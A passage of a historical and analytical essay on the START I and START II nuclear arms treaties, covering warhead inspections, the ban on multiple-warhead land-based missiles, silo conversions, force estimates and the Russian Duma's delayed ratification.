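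Another rule discouraged a country from removing warheads from old missiles to make room for new missiles that carried many. If a country downloaded an ICBM type other than the Minuteman III to four warheads, it could not attribute more than four to any new type of ICBM. It also could not download any new type. START II would have relaxed several of these limits, including the one on platforms.

### Looking under the nose cone

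START I allowed each side to inspect the other's deployed missiles up to ten times a year, with no more than two inspections at any one base. In 1970, Ronald Spiers had expected Moscow to refuse such inspections. According to the US State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol*, inspectors could normally look at one missile per visit, and visits could begin in the summer of 1995, 205 days after the treaty entered into force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* puts the annual total for all four kinds of short-notice inspection at 28.

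The inspecting country gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team would land, but did not have to say which base it would inspect. According to the protocol text published by the Federation of American Scientists, it named the base between four and 24 hours after the team was due to arrive. Within an hour of that, the host had to freeze activity at the base, which meant it could not open closed silos, start removing missiles or their front sections, or send submarines out of the surrounding waters.

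At the base, an escort gave the team leader a map of the silos, and the leader picked one in writing. If the host said that silo was empty, the leader picked another and could also have the first one opened. If the first silo held a missile, the team could inspect that missile too, without using up another inspection.

The host then had up to eight hours to drive the inspectors to the silo, or three hours to take them to a submarine. Silos look similar from ground level, so the inspectors checked the location with a satellite receiver. From no more than 50 metres away, they watched the host open the silo door and made sure that no vehicle carried off a reentry vehicle.

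The US State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* describes how inspectors counted a missile's warheads. The host could prepare the missile's front section out of the inspectors' sight, in the silo, a vehicle or a building. In a building, the inspectors first searched the viewing area for other reentry vehicles, then watched or sealed every exit. The host removed the outer shroud and could put covers over the reentry vehicles and the platform. The inspectors had already examined these covers, and measured any hard ones, to make sure they could not hide an extra warhead. They then had 15 minutes to view the front section from no more than five metres away.

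The covers let the inspectors count the warheads without studying their design. If the inspectors saw too many objects, the host had to prove to their satisfaction that the extra ones were not reentry vehicles. A radiation detector could not settle this, according to the Federation of American Scientists version of the commentary, because a cone with no nuclear weapon inside still met the treaty's definition of a reentry vehicle.

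### What ten inspections could catch

If a fraction f of a country's missiles carries too many warheads, and inspectors choose n missiles at random, the chance that they find at least one violation is 1 − (1 − f)^n. This gives:

| Share of missiles overloaded | Chance of discovery in one year (10 inspections) | In three years (30 inspections) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 26 percent |
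| 5 percent | 40 percent | 79 percent |
| 10 percent | 65 percent | 96 percent |
| 20 percent | 89 percent | Over 99 percent |

Real inspections were less random than this. Inspectors could not check submarines at sea or in dry dock, and a country could have concentrated its violations at one base, where it would face at most two inspections a year. If a fifth of the missiles at that base were overloaded, two inspections would have had a 36 percent chance of finding one. But cheating on this scale would have added few warheads to a force of thousands, and one discovery could have ended the treaty. The inspections strongly deterred large violations, but they could not stop a government from leaving the treaty and reloading its missiles openly.

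### Seven warheads reduced to three

The Soviet SS-N-18 submarine missile shows how the rules worked together. In 1987 the two governments agreed to count each missile as carrying seven warheads. Late in 1990 Soviet officials announced that they had cut the load to three on every missile. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter to US secretary of state James Baker on 30 December. He wrote that the Soviet Union had destroyed all its seven-warhead front ends and no longer made them, and that the new ones could not hold more than three.

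The treaty therefore listed the SS-N-18 at three from the start, but charged the four missing warheads against the Soviet ration. The Senate committee's report gives 208 of these missiles for December 1994:

| | At seven each | At three each |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted on 208 missiles | 1,456 | 624 |
| Charged against the ration of 1,250 | 0 | 832 |
| Most covered reentry vehicles an inspector should see on one missile | 7 | 3 |
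| Warheads the country could later put back | 0 | 832 |

Moscow had used 832 of the 1,250 warhead removals it was allowed, so it could have removed only 418 more from other missiles. Scrapping SS-N-18s would have freed part of the allowance. The Congressional Research Service expected the SS-N-18 force to shrink to 128 missiles under START I. Those missiles would have used 512 removals and left 738, although the separate ceiling would have limited removals from other types to 500.

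An inspector who saw three covered cones could confirm that the missile complied that day. The host could also cover the platform, so the count alone did not show how many more warheads it could hold. To judge that capacity, the United States relied partly on Shevardnadze's assurance. If the assurance was true, putting the 832 warheads back would have required new platforms for all 208 missiles as well as the reentry vehicles. If the Soviet Union had instead taken two warheads off each missile and kept the old platforms, it could have put 416 back without making new platforms.

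### Sharing the test data

The 40 percent rule depended on how much a missile could lift, which an inspection could not show. Analysts needed telemetry to work that out, and SALT II had forbidden encrypting it only when doing so impeded verification. START I replaced that vague standard with a general duty to share telemetry. During each flight test, a country had to broadcast all the measurements taken on board, without encrypting or jamming them or sending them in a narrow beam. Afterwards it had to give the other side tapes of the whole broadcast and data to help interpret them.

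Each side was entitled to every channel of the other's test data, so the United States could have a clear rule without revealing which channels it could intercept. The testing country still decided what to measure. It could also withhold data on up to eleven flights a year, by encrypting it or recording it in a capsule, but no more than four of those flights could involve any one missile type that had flown with a bus. A flight that used both methods counted twice.

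To address the lack of agreed weights, the treaty similarly required each government to declare the technical characteristics of its missiles, including throw-weight, and to exhibit one of each type for the other to inspect. In a dispute like the one over the SS-25, the two sides would at least have started from the same figure.

### Trouble with inspections

Disagreements over the inspections went to a standing body, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. At one session, the United States got Russia to affirm that escorts who said an object was not a reentry vehicle had to prove it. Without that requirement, a host could have hidden an extra warhead by claiming it was something else. The dispute was over what the host had to prove, and the American statement did not accuse Russia of overloading a missile.

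The commission also amended the inspection rules several times, including the rule on which submarines had to stay where they were once a team had named a base to inspect. Both governments seem to have found the system worth keeping, since they agreed to use it for START II. New START, the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, kept similar inspections but counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile instead of an attributed number.

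### Half of the SS-18s

START I required a larger percentage cut in heavy ICBMs than in any other category. The Soviet Union had to cut its SS-18 launchers from 308 to 154, and in letters exchanged at the signing it promised to eliminate at least 22 a year, enough to complete the cut in seven years. It could not meet the target by converting silos to hold lighter missiles. The treaty also banned new types of heavy ICBM and any increase in the throw-weight of the SS-18.

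The treaty also barred the Soviet Union from downloading its remaining SS-18s, because they had the most room for reloading. If Moscow had been able to declare 154 of them at six warheads each, it could have put the other 616 warheads on different missiles, then later refilled the SS-18s. The treaty instead counted ten warheads against the Soviet limit for every SS-18 Moscow kept.

The breakup of the Soviet Union accounted for much of the required cut in SS-18s. In 1992, 104 of the 308 missiles were in Kazakhstan, which promised to eliminate all the strategic weapons on its territory. That left Russia with 204, 50 above the limit. By September 1995 Kazakhstan's total had fallen to 48 launchers, which were still counted as carrying 480 warheads although all the warheads had gone to Russia.

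The cut improved crisis stability much less than its size would lead one to expect, because each remaining SS-18 still carried ten warheads and the United States was closing silos too. In 1990 the Soviet Union had 3,080 SS-18 warheads for 1,000 American silos, or about 3.1 per silo. START I left 1,540 of those warheads, and the Congressional Research Service expected the United States to keep 550 ICBMs, which works out to 2.8 warheads per silo. Russia could have aimed two warheads at every silo using 110 SS-18s and kept the other 44 missiles in reserve.

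## START II: the terms of the ban on multiple-warhead land-based missiles

START I left both countries with land-based missiles that carried as many as ten warheads. On 3 January 1993, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in Moscow. The treaty would have banned ICBMs with more than one warhead and limited each side to 3,500 warheads in total.

Russia was short of money and might have cut its arsenal without a treaty. But Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that economics would push Russia to keep the newer SS-18s and SS-24s, with ten warheads each, and scrap its submarines and single-warhead mobile missiles, because that was the cheapest way to shrink. It would take only 350 of the ten-warhead missiles to carry 3,500 warheads. A treaty that limited only the total number of warheads would have allowed this, and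 the resulting force would have been smaller but more vulnerable to a first strike.

### The bargain of 1992

Bush made his first offer in the State of the Union address on 28 January 1992. He would cut the American arsenal further, reportedly to 4,700 warheads, if both countries eliminated all their MIRVed ICBMs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology, *START II*, reports that he also promised to reduce the Minuteman III from three warheads to one and to cut submarine warheads to a third below the level expected under START I. In the same speech he cancelled the small single-warhead missile developed on the Scowcroft Commission's advice. The United States could do without it because it already had hundreds of Minuteman IIIs that would comply with the ban once two warheads were removed from each.

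Yeltsin replied on television the next day, suggesting a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. He reportedly wanted single warheads on submarine missiles as well as on ICBMs. He accepted the ban on MIRVed ICBMs in principle but thought Bush's version unfair. Bush's proposal mainly restricted land-based missiles, where Russia was strongest, and left the United States ahead in bombers and submarine warheads.

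The United States resolved the impasse by agreeing to deeper cuts in submarine warheads. The Congressional Research Service expected American submarines to carry 3,456 warheads under START I, so Bush's offer to remove a third would have left about 2,300. The final treaty allowed 1,750. In return, Yeltsin dropped the idea of limiting submarine missiles to one warhead each. The two presidents signed a Joint Understanding based on this compromise in Washington on 17 June, along with a separate statement on missile defence cooperation.

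In the autumn Russia made proposals that departed from the June understanding, and the Americans feared that some would make it easier to break out of the treaty. Russia also worried about the cost of switching to single-warhead missiles. In the last weeks of December the United States made two concessions. Russia could keep 105 of its six-warhead SS-19s if it reduced them to one warhead each, and it could put single-warhead missiles into 90 of its SS-18 silos. In return Russia agreed to destroy every SS-18 missile.

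START II was to count the weapons each type of bomber was "actually equipped" to carry, instead of using START I's loose counting rules. Russian negotiators wanted to count every point on the aircraft where a weapon could hang. The Americans objected that this would greatly overstate what their bombers carried on a real mission. The White House's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993) calls this one of the most difficult issues in the talks. The two sides settled it in an exchange of letters. The US secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, guaranteed that no American bomber would ever carry more nuclear weapons than the declared number, and the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, accepted the guarantee on 31 December, three days before the signing.

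### The limits

START II set its ceilings in two phases:

| Warheads on each side | START I | START II, first phase | START II, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | 6,000 | 3,800–4,250 | 3,000–3,500 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | No separate limit | 1,200 | 0 |
| Heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | 650 | 0 |
| SLBMs | No separate limit | 2,160 | 1,750 |

Only the upper figure in each range was binding, so either country could go lower. The first phase was to end seven years after START I entered into force, which meant December 2001, and the second on 1 January 2003. If the two governments agreed on a programme of American aid within a year of START II's entry into force, they would have to finish the reductions by the end of 2000.

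The interim ceilings would have kept Russia from leaving its SS-18s until last. A limit of 650 warheads on heavy missiles allowed 65 SS-18s, so Russia would have had to remove an average of about 35 a year from the original 308, compared with the 22 a year it had promised under START I. The treaty required "sustained" reductions but set no annual quota, because a country could not take credit for removing warheads from ICBMs until it had finished the work at a whole base.

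### Which missiles could stay

From 1 January 2003, neither country could produce, acquire, flight-test or deploy an ICBM to which the treaty attributed more than one warhead. According to the White House analysis, the ban on acquiring such missiles from other countries was aimed particularly at Ukraine, which still had advanced missile factories. Each side also had to destroy its launchers for these missiles, including those used for tests and training, or convert them for single-warhead missiles.

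Because START II used START I's system of attribution, a country could not make a ten-warhead missile legal by quietly leaving nine warheads off. It had to download the missile officially, and the rules limited how many warheads could come off. START I allowed up to four. START II allowed five, but only on 105 ICBMs of one existing type. A missile's normal load therefore decided whether it could survive the ban:

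| Missile | Normal load | Warheads to remove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 3 | 2 | All could stay, with one warhead each |
| MX, or Peacekeeper (US) | 10 | 9 | Out of service |
| SS-19 (Russia) | 6 | 5 | 105 of 170 could stay, with one warhead each |
| SS-24 (Russia) | 10 | 9 | Out of service |
| SS-18 (Russia) | 10 | Downloading prohibited | All destroyed |

START II required the MX and SS-24 to be removed from their launchers, but allowed the missiles to be used to launch satellites. They could fly only from space launch sites and could not carry reentry vehicles.

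A complete ban was easier to check than a ceiling. Some SS-24s travelled on railway cars, and rail launchers were generally the hardest deployed weapons to count. Under a ceiling, an American analyst who spotted an SS-24 would have had to work out whether the total exceeded the limit. Under the ban, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee pointed out, a single SS-24 in any launcher after 2003 would have been a clear violation, unless it was at a space launch site.

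### The 105 SS-19s

Russia wanted to keep SS-19s because each one saved it from building a new single-warhead missile. It had 170 on its own territory, and Ukraine had another 130. START II let Russia keep 105, which had to stay in silos that had held SS-19s when the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991. Russia had to destroy the other 65 silos or convert them for single-warhead missiles.

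To save money, START II also exempted both sides from START I's rule that a country removing more than two warheads from a multiple-warhead land-based missile had to replace the missile's warhead platform. An SS-19 reduced to one warhead could therefore keep its six-warhead platform, with five positions empty.

Russia could have put 525 warheads back on its SS-19s in a short time, which the committee called "one of the most obvious break-out potentials in the START II Treaty". The treaty banned this, and inspectors could look under the nose cones during the ten warhead inspections a year that START I provided. But START II added no inspections for the SS-19s, and counting one warhead on a missile would not have shown an inspector how quickly Russia could load the other five.

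### Concrete and a ring

The treaty was much stricter about the SS-18 silos. START I would have left Russia with 154, and START II required it to destroy 64. Russia could convert the other 90, which saved it some of the cost of moving to a single-warhead force. The Americans worried that Russia might later put heavy missiles back in the converted silos, so the conversion had to make the silos physically unsuitable for them.

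Russia would pour concrete into the bottom of each silo to a height of five metres, making it too shallow for an SS-18. It would also fit a ring near the top, no more than 2.9 metres across and so narrower than the missile. The ring had to be attached so that nobody could remove it without destroying it. The launch canister, the tube that holds a missile and from which it is fired, could be no wider than 2.5 metres in a converted silo.

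Russia had to give 30 days' notice before it poured any concrete. American inspectors could then watch the whole process with a clear view of the silo's interior. They would measure from the lower edge of the closed silo door to the floor before the pouring, and to the top of the concrete after it hardened. Russia suggested a cheaper method, in which the inspectors would take both measurements but not watch the pouring. The Americans were interested if someone could find equipment to confirm that the fill was sound. Under either method, the inspectors could also measure the ring uncovered.

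Once the new missiles were in place, the United States could make four extra warhead inspections a year at the converted silos. Inspectors would check that the missile had one reentry vehicle, that the ring was still there, and that the visible part of the canister matched the SS-25 canister Russia had exhibited. If Russia had hidden illegal missiles in nine of the 90 silos, four random inspections a year would have had about a 34 percent chance of finding at least one in a year, and 72 percent over three years, by the formula used for START I.

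The committee found a gap in these rules. After the agreed conversion, Russia could do further work on a silo to fit its new missile, and nobody had a right to observe that work. Russia could in theory have adapted the silo for a different missile, perhaps a submarine missile with several warheads. The treaty's limit on the canister would not have prevented every such substitution. Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, promised in a letter to his American counterpart, Dick Cheney, that Russia would use only missiles of the SS-25 type. The White House called the letter politically binding, while the committee considered it legally binding. The letter's other promises also appeared in the treaty or its protocol, so this disagreement mattered only for the choice of missile.

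### Cutting up the SS-18s

START I had generally required countries to destroy launchers but let them keep the missiles. Under START II, Russia kept 90 SS-18 silos, so the same rule could have left it with spare missiles and a reason to remove the concrete from those silos. START II therefore required Russia to eliminate every SS-18, including those in storage, along with the canisters.

Russia could destroy its SS-18 missiles by launching them into space or by cutting them up in front of American inspectors. Before the inspectors arrived, Russia would remove the reentry vehicles, drain the fuel and separate the stages. The inspectors could measure the pieces to confirm that they came from an SS-18. They had to be there in person because satellites could not distinguish a real missile from a dummy. Russian workers would then cut each stage and engine nozzle in two, and cut up and crush the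 bus, including the platform for the warheads.

The warheads themselves would survive, as under START I, and Russia could also keep the guidance equipment.

Many of the SS-18s were still in Kazakhstan, which was not a party to START II. Kozyrev promised to "spare no effort" to have them returned to Russia for destruction, and Eagleburger replied that the United States was signing on the understanding that this would happen. Both countries also agreed not to transfer heavy missiles to anyone, starting when they signed the treaty rather than when it was ratified. START I had not prevented Russia from giving SS-18s to the other former Soviet republics.

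The United States would have paid for almost all the inspections of SS-18s and their silos, since it had no heavy missiles for Russia to inspect. The committee reported an early estimate that START II would cost the United States $201.9 million in total from 1995 to 2003. Only $21.1 million of this was for checking on Russia, including $12.6 million for the silo conversions. The largest item, $110 million, was for taking warheads off American submarine missiles.

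### The forces that would have resulted

The Congressional Research Service estimated what each side would deploy. The table gives its figures, as printed in the committee's report:

| | US, December 1994 | US, START I | US, START II | Russia, December 1994 | Russia, START I | Russia, START II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM warheads | 2,499 | 1,444 | 500 | 6,078 | 2,800 | 805 |
| SLBM warheads | 3,648 | 3,456 | 1,680 | 2,560 | 2,096 | 1,712 |
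| Bomber weapons | 4,884 | 4,504 | 1,260 | 1,784 | 1,888 | 744 |
| Total | 11,031 | 9,404 | 3,440 | 10,422 | 6,784 | 3,261 |

The totals under START I exceed 6,000 because that treaty undercounted bomber weapons. The figure of 744 for Russian bombers under START II is doubtful because a more detailed table in the same report lists 57 bombers with 16 weapons each and five with 12, for a total of 972. Using 972 raises the Russian total to 3,489.

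Russia would have needed more land-based missiles under START II than under START I, even though they would have carried far fewer warheads in total. The Service expected Russia to have 550 ICBMs with 2,800 warheads under the first treaty, and 805 with one warhead each under the second. Of the 805, 105 would be SS-19s and 700 would be missiles of the SS-25 type, almost twice as many of that type as Russia had at the end of 1994. The treaty did not require Russia to build the additional 346 SS-25-type missiles, but without them it would have fallen well below the United States in total warheads. This helps to explain why the December concessions were all meant to save money. The United States would have needed no new land-based missiles.

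The change also made part of the verification harder, because most of the new Russian missiles would probably have been on trucks rather than in fixed silos. Robert Gates, then the director of central intelligence, had testified during the debate on START I that the secret production and deployment of mobile missiles was the kind of cheating that would worry him most. But the ban also made a dangerous violation harder to carry out, since each hidden missile would have added only one warhead. William Perry, the defense secretary, thought that a violation would have to involve "many hundreds" of warheads to matter militarily. To reach that number, Russia would have had to build and hide hundreds of SS-25s, compared with fewer than a hundred SS-24s. START I already gave the United States a permanent monitoring post at the Votkinsk factory, where Russia made the SS-25.

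### Why submarines kept their multiple warheads

Exempting submarine missiles made sense mainly because submarines at sea, unlike silos, are hard to find. Under START II, the United States planned to have 14 Trident submarines, each carrying 24 missiles with five warheads per missile, for a total of 1,680 warheads. Yeltsin's reported proposal to allow only one warhead per submarine missile would have cut that total to 336. If 65 percent survived a first strike, as the committee assumed, the number of surviving warheads would have fallen from 1,092 to about 218. To deploy 1,680 single-warhead missiles at sea, the United States would have needed 70 Tridents.

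A rule of one warhead for every missile would therefore have removed warheads from submarines, where they were safest. Yeltsin might have answered that a few hundred surviving warheads are plenty for deterrence. That may well be right, but it supports smaller forces in general and does not show that multiple warheads on submarines encourage a first strike.

A better objection is that even if a submarine can survive an attack, its missiles may still threaten the other side. The committee noted that the American Trident II missile was widely believed to be able to destroy hardened targets. The December concessions would have left Russia with at least 195 missiles in silos, 105 of them SS-19s and 90 in converted SS-18 silos. Attacking each silo with two warheads would take 390 warheads, or 78 Trident IIs carrying five each. If each warhead had the 80 percent chance of success used in earlier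 examples, the attack would destroy about 187 missiles, or 2.4 for each one fired. The Trident II would therefore have met the test that made analysts so afraid of the SS-18.

The United States would still have used more warheads than it destroyed, 390 against 187, and any Russian missile on the road or at sea would have survived. By limiting each Russian silo-based missile to one warhead, START II made the silos much less worth attacking, whatever the Americans had on their submarines, but it did little to reduce the American ability to attack them.

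The case for the exemption also depended on how each navy operated. The 65 percent survival rate was for Tridents under normal American practice. In his January 1992 statement, Yeltsin announced that Russia had halved the number of missile submarines on patrol, according to NTI. A submarine in port is more dangerous to leave exposed than any silo, because one warhead might destroy every missile on board. About 30 percent of Russia's missile warheads were on submarines at the end of 1994, and by the Congressional Research Service's estimates, START II would have raised that share to 68 percent. This shift would have improved stability only if Russia kept enough of its submarines at sea, which the treaty could not make it do.

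### Who gained from the exemption

By the numbers alone, the United States did not get the better deal. Compared with the forces expected under START I, the United States would have cut its submarine warheads by 51 percent, and Russia would have cut its own by 18 percent. The American total would have fallen by 63 percent and the Russian total by about half. The committee listed the MX, bombers and submarine warheads as American advantages that the United States was trading for the elimination of the SS-18 and the other MIRVed ICBMs.

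The American cuts would have been much easier to reverse, however. The United States could meet the ceiling on submarine warheads by removing some from each Trident and keeping the old platforms. Russia's submarine missiles were expected to carry their full loads, so it would have had no empty positions at sea to fill. These are the warheads each side could have put back on the missiles in the Service's estimate:

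| Missiles | Change in load | Warheads restored |
|---|---|---|
| 336 Trident IIs (US) | 5 to 8 | 1,008 |
| 500 Minuteman IIIs (US), if the United States kept the three-warhead buses | 1 to 3 | 1,000 |
| 105 SS-19s (Russia) | 1 to 6 | 525 |

The treaty prohibited all this reloading, but either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The United States also planned to move its B-1B bombers to conventional missions, and the treaty allowed it to return them to nuclear missions after 90 days' notice. Russian opponents complained that the Americans had obtained terms for "reducing without destroying". According to NTI, a 1998 report by the analytical staff of the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, repeated the complaint.

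The complaint was justified, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee came close to confirming it. The committee worried about the 525 warheads Russia could return to its missiles, but it counted on Tridents and B-1Bs as insurance against a Russian breakout of as many as 2,500 warheads. It also urged the administration to store the old Minuteman buses if they were replaced. An American senator could regard this as a hedge, but a Russian planner would have seen that the United States could return roughly 2,000 warheads to its missiles, about four times as many as Russia could.

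This advantage came mostly from letting both sides keep their old platforms, and only partly from exempting submarines. The negotiators could have left several warheads on each Trident and still required a new platform with only four or five warhead positions, as START I would have done for a reduction of three or more warheads. Reloading would then have required new hardware as well as spare warheads. This rule would also have required the United States to pay for hundreds of new platforms and Russia to fit new ones to the 105 SS-19s it was keeping to save money.

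## Why the START II ban never entered into force

START II never became binding because the US Senate and the Russian parliament approved different packages. In January 1996 the Senate consented to the treaty as Bush and Yeltsin had signed it. The two governments then moved its deadlines and signed several agreements on missile defence, and the Russian parliament approved the treaty with these additions in April 2000. Russian law barred the exchange of ratification documents until the United States had approved the additions too, and the Senate never voted on them.

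### The Senate's conditions

The Senate approved the treaty on 26 January 1996 by 87 votes to 4, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record (1996), which lists the senators by name. Later accounts differ, and NTI's chronology gives 84 to 7. The four opponents were John Ashcroft, James Inhofe, Robert Smith and Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee.

The resolution of approval, first drafted by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, contained two provisions that later proved important. Under one, ratifying START II did not oblige the United States to accept any change or extension of the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. Under the other, any later agreement altering START II, including its timetable, should come back to the Senate. If Russia asked for more time or for assurances about missile defence, the treaty would need another two-thirds vote.

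The resolution also called missile defences "a necessary part of new deterrent strategies". Bush and Yeltsin had signed a statement on missile defence cooperation in June 1992, and the resolution cited it as proof that both governments thought such defences were compatible with cuts in missiles. Many members of the Duma thought the two were incompatible.

### Hundreds of new missiles

Yeltsin submitted START II to the Duma in 1995. That October an internal Duma report recommended changing the treaty so that Russia could keep its MIRVed ICBMs, according to NTI. These missiles carried more than half of Russia's strategic warheads, and Russia could not afford to replace them.

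Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defence committee, said in 1996 that Russia would need 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles to reach the level the treaty allowed. He put the cost at $40 billion to $50 billion, including silos and infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma*, an April 2000 report for the US Congress. That is roughly $70 million to $80 million per missile.

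Russia was building such missiles very slowly. It deployed the first two SS-27s, larger successors to the single-warhead SS-25, in December 1997. Podvig (1998), in *The Russian Strategic Forces*, assumed that it could produce ten a year, a rate at which 500 would take half a century. His forecast for January 2008 implies roughly this force under START II:

| Russian weapons in January 2008 | Warheads |
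|---|---|
| 45 SS-25s and 110 SS-27s | 155 |
| 105 SS-19s with one warhead each | 105 |
| 3 Typhoon submarines, 60 missiles with 10 warheads each | 600 |
| 5 Delta IV submarines, 80 missiles with 4 each | 320 |
| 2 new submarines, 24 missiles with 4 each | 96 |
| 69 bombers | 800 |
| Total | 2,076 |

Podvig thought that without START II, Russia could keep 3,500 to 4,000 warheads, almost half of them on MIRVed missiles in silos. By his figures, Russia would lose 1,400 to 1,900 warheads under the ban and end up far below the treaty's ceiling of 3,500, which the United States could easily reach.

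The treaty's Russian defenders replied that the old missiles would wear out anyway. Podvig's account of the missiles' service lives shows that they would, but slightly later than the defenders claimed. The SS-24s were unlikely to last long, because their designers and factory were in Ukraine and the Russian authorities considered the rail-based version unsafe to move on the national network. The newest SS-18s had a planned life of 15 years, which Russia could probably stretch to 20, keeping them in service until 2009 to 2011. Russia also had a few dozen older SS-18s that it had never fueled, and these could last until 2010 to 2015. The military planned to keep the SS-19s for 25 years, until 2007 to 2010.

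Without the ban, Russia could therefore have delayed the decline by keeping many of these missiles a few years past 2007, but it would have needed a new MIRVed missile to maintain a force of 4,000 warheads after that. Podvig thought that developing one would almost certainly cost more than dismantling the existing missiles.

The Russian government was more pessimistic than Podvig. *START II and the ABM Treaty* (Diakov and Podvig, 1999) reports that a programme Russia's Security Council approved in the summer of 1998 forecast no more than 1,500 strategic warheads in ten years under the best circumstances. Yuri Maslyukov, a Communist politician, thought the number could fall to 300 by 2010.

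A forecast that Russia would have only 1,500 warheads helped the case for ratification. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, warned that the United States would keep more than 8,000 if Russia rejected the treaty, an advantage of more than five to one. Under START II the United States planned to deploy about 3,440, which would have reduced its advantage to 2.3 to one.

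### Two thousand warheads in storage

These ratios exclude the roughly 2,000 warheads the United States could put back on its Tridents and Minuteman IIIs. Two Russian critics, Alexei Podberezkin and Anton Surikov, complained in 1998 about the same number of "unloaded" warheads. If the United States left the treaty and reloaded them all, it would have about 5,450 deployed warheads, 3.6 times the Russian government's forecast for its own force.

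The size of the reserve depended heavily on how the United States chose to meet the limit. Mehuron's *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal* describes a 1992 plan for 18 Trident submarines with 1,728 warheads, or four on each of 432 missiles. Restoring those missiles to eight warheads each would have added 1,728. With another 1,000 for the Minuteman IIIs, the reserve would have been about 2,700. The later plan for 14 submarines had nearly the same number of warheads at sea but about 700 fewer in reserve.

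Podvig thought the best Russian argument for START II was that it would reduce the American ability to destroy missiles in silos, by eliminating the MX and taking warheads off the Tridents. But he also thought the American warhead reserve badly weakened this argument, since the United States could restore much of that ability if it left the treaty.

### More time and a promise of START III

Clinton and Yeltsin tried to answer these objections when they met in Helsinki in March 1997. They agreed to give Russia more time to eliminate its missiles and to negotiate a further treaty, START III, with a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads.

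The US and Russian foreign ministers signed a protocol on 26 September that moved START II's final deadline from 1 January 2003 to 31 December 2007. The interim limits would apply from the end of 2004. Russian officials argued that the extra five years meant Russia would not have to spend more on eliminating missiles, because the missiles would have reached the end of their service lives by then.

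The protocol spread the cost of destroying missiles over a longer period, but Russia would lose the use of its MIRVed ICBMs only a year later than under the original treaty. In letters exchanged the same day, both governments promised that by the end of 2003 they would deactivate all the weapons due for elimination, either by removing their warheads or by other agreed steps. Russia added in its letter that it expected START III to be in force well before then. The United States took note of this but did not promise that START III would be in force by then.

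The proposed START III ceiling was close to the 2,100 warheads that Podvig expected Russia to have under START II, so Russia would not need to build hundreds of missiles to match the United States. The Helsinki statement also called for measures to make the reductions irreversible. These mattered as much as the ceiling, because without them the United States could meet a lower limit by unloading more warheads and keeping them in reserve. Going from 3,440 to 2,500 this way would have raised its reserve from about 2,000 to about 2,950. Diakov and Podvig proposed that both countries dismantle the warheads they removed, which they estimated would cut the reserve roughly tenfold.

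The United States would not begin formal negotiations on START III until START II was in force. Podvig pointed out that Russia would then have little to bargain with, since its arsenal would shrink to the START III level whether or not the talks succeeded. If the talks had failed by 2003, it would be too late for Russia to go back to a START I force. Opponents of ratification feared that Russia would accept START II hoping for a better treaty and end up with only START II.

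Supporters such as Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Duma, answered that rejecting START II would not improve Russia's bargaining position, because its forces would shrink anyway while American forces stayed at START I levels. This is a strong argument for limiting American forces, but it does not explain why Washington would later agree to revise a treaty that suited it. Podvig suggested settling the main terms of START III in a framework agreement before the Duma voted, much as the Joint Understanding of June 1992 had preceded START II. Russian deputies would then have known what Russia would get in return for giving up its MIRVed missiles. The two governments held consultations and exchanged draft texts in 2000 but never concluded START III.

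### The Duma puts off its vote

Yeltsin resubmitted the treaty with its protocol in April 1998. That month he forced the Duma to accept Sergei Kiriyenko as prime minister, and many deputies retaliated by refusing to consider his other priorities. In June, fewer than 50 of the 450 deputies came to a meeting on START II with the defence and foreign ministers. Podvig had written earlier that year that the opposition was "largely politically motivated" and had little to do with the treaty's real faults.

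By the end of November the Duma had a draft ratification law and planned to debate it in December. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment that month, the Moscow analyst Alexander Pikayev thought Yeltsin finally had a real chance of ratification because the Communists were ready to help him. But the Communists first held up the debate because they wanted a law guaranteeing money for the nuclear forces. Then, on 16 December, the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq. The Duma condemned the attack by 394 votes to 1 and put the treaty aside.

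The Duma took the treaty up again in March 1999 and scheduled a vote for 2 April. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in late March, and the Duma cancelled the vote.

NATO's expansion into Central and Eastern Europe was a more lasting grievance. Rokhlin argued that short-range nuclear weapons placed in the new member states would become strategic weapons, because they could reach important targets inside Russia. Other deputies said that Russia now needed a larger nuclear force to make up for its weak conventional forces. American officials saw no connection between the expansion and START II and thought that the Duma was using the treaty as leverage.

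### Why missile defence mattered to a ban on MIRVs

In January 1999 the United States announced that it would seek changes to the ABM Treaty so it could build a national missile defence site in Alaska. The treaty, as amended in 1974, allowed each country one site with no more than 100 interceptors, and the United States had chosen North Dakota for its site.

Defences matter more when each missile carries fewer warheads. Suppose 20 Russian missiles survive an American first strike, and the United States has 100 interceptors, each with an even chance of destroying one warhead. If every missile carries one warhead, the United States can fire five interceptors at each. Each warhead then gets through with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, and an average of 0.6 warheads arrive. If every missile carries ten warheads, the interceptors destroy an average of 50 of the 200, and 150 arrive.

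This result depends on the total number of warheads, so 200 surviving single-warhead missiles would achieve the same thing. But Russia would have to build and protect ten times as many missiles, when it could barely afford ten new ones a year. Several deputies therefore argued that MIRVed ICBMs were the cheapest way to get through a defence. The United States had justified its own MIRVs the same way in the 1960s.

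The problem would grow as Russia's arsenal shrank. Maslyukov warned that if Russia had 300 warheads, even a limited defence could put its ability to retaliate in serious doubt. If a first strike destroyed four fifths of them, the remaining 60 would be fewer than the 100 interceptors the ABM Treaty already permitted. Few deputies believed an American system would stay small. Diakov and Podvig noted that the United States could deploy most of the key parts of a national defence, including satellites to track warheads and improved radars, without breaking the letter of the treaty, and then add interceptors later.

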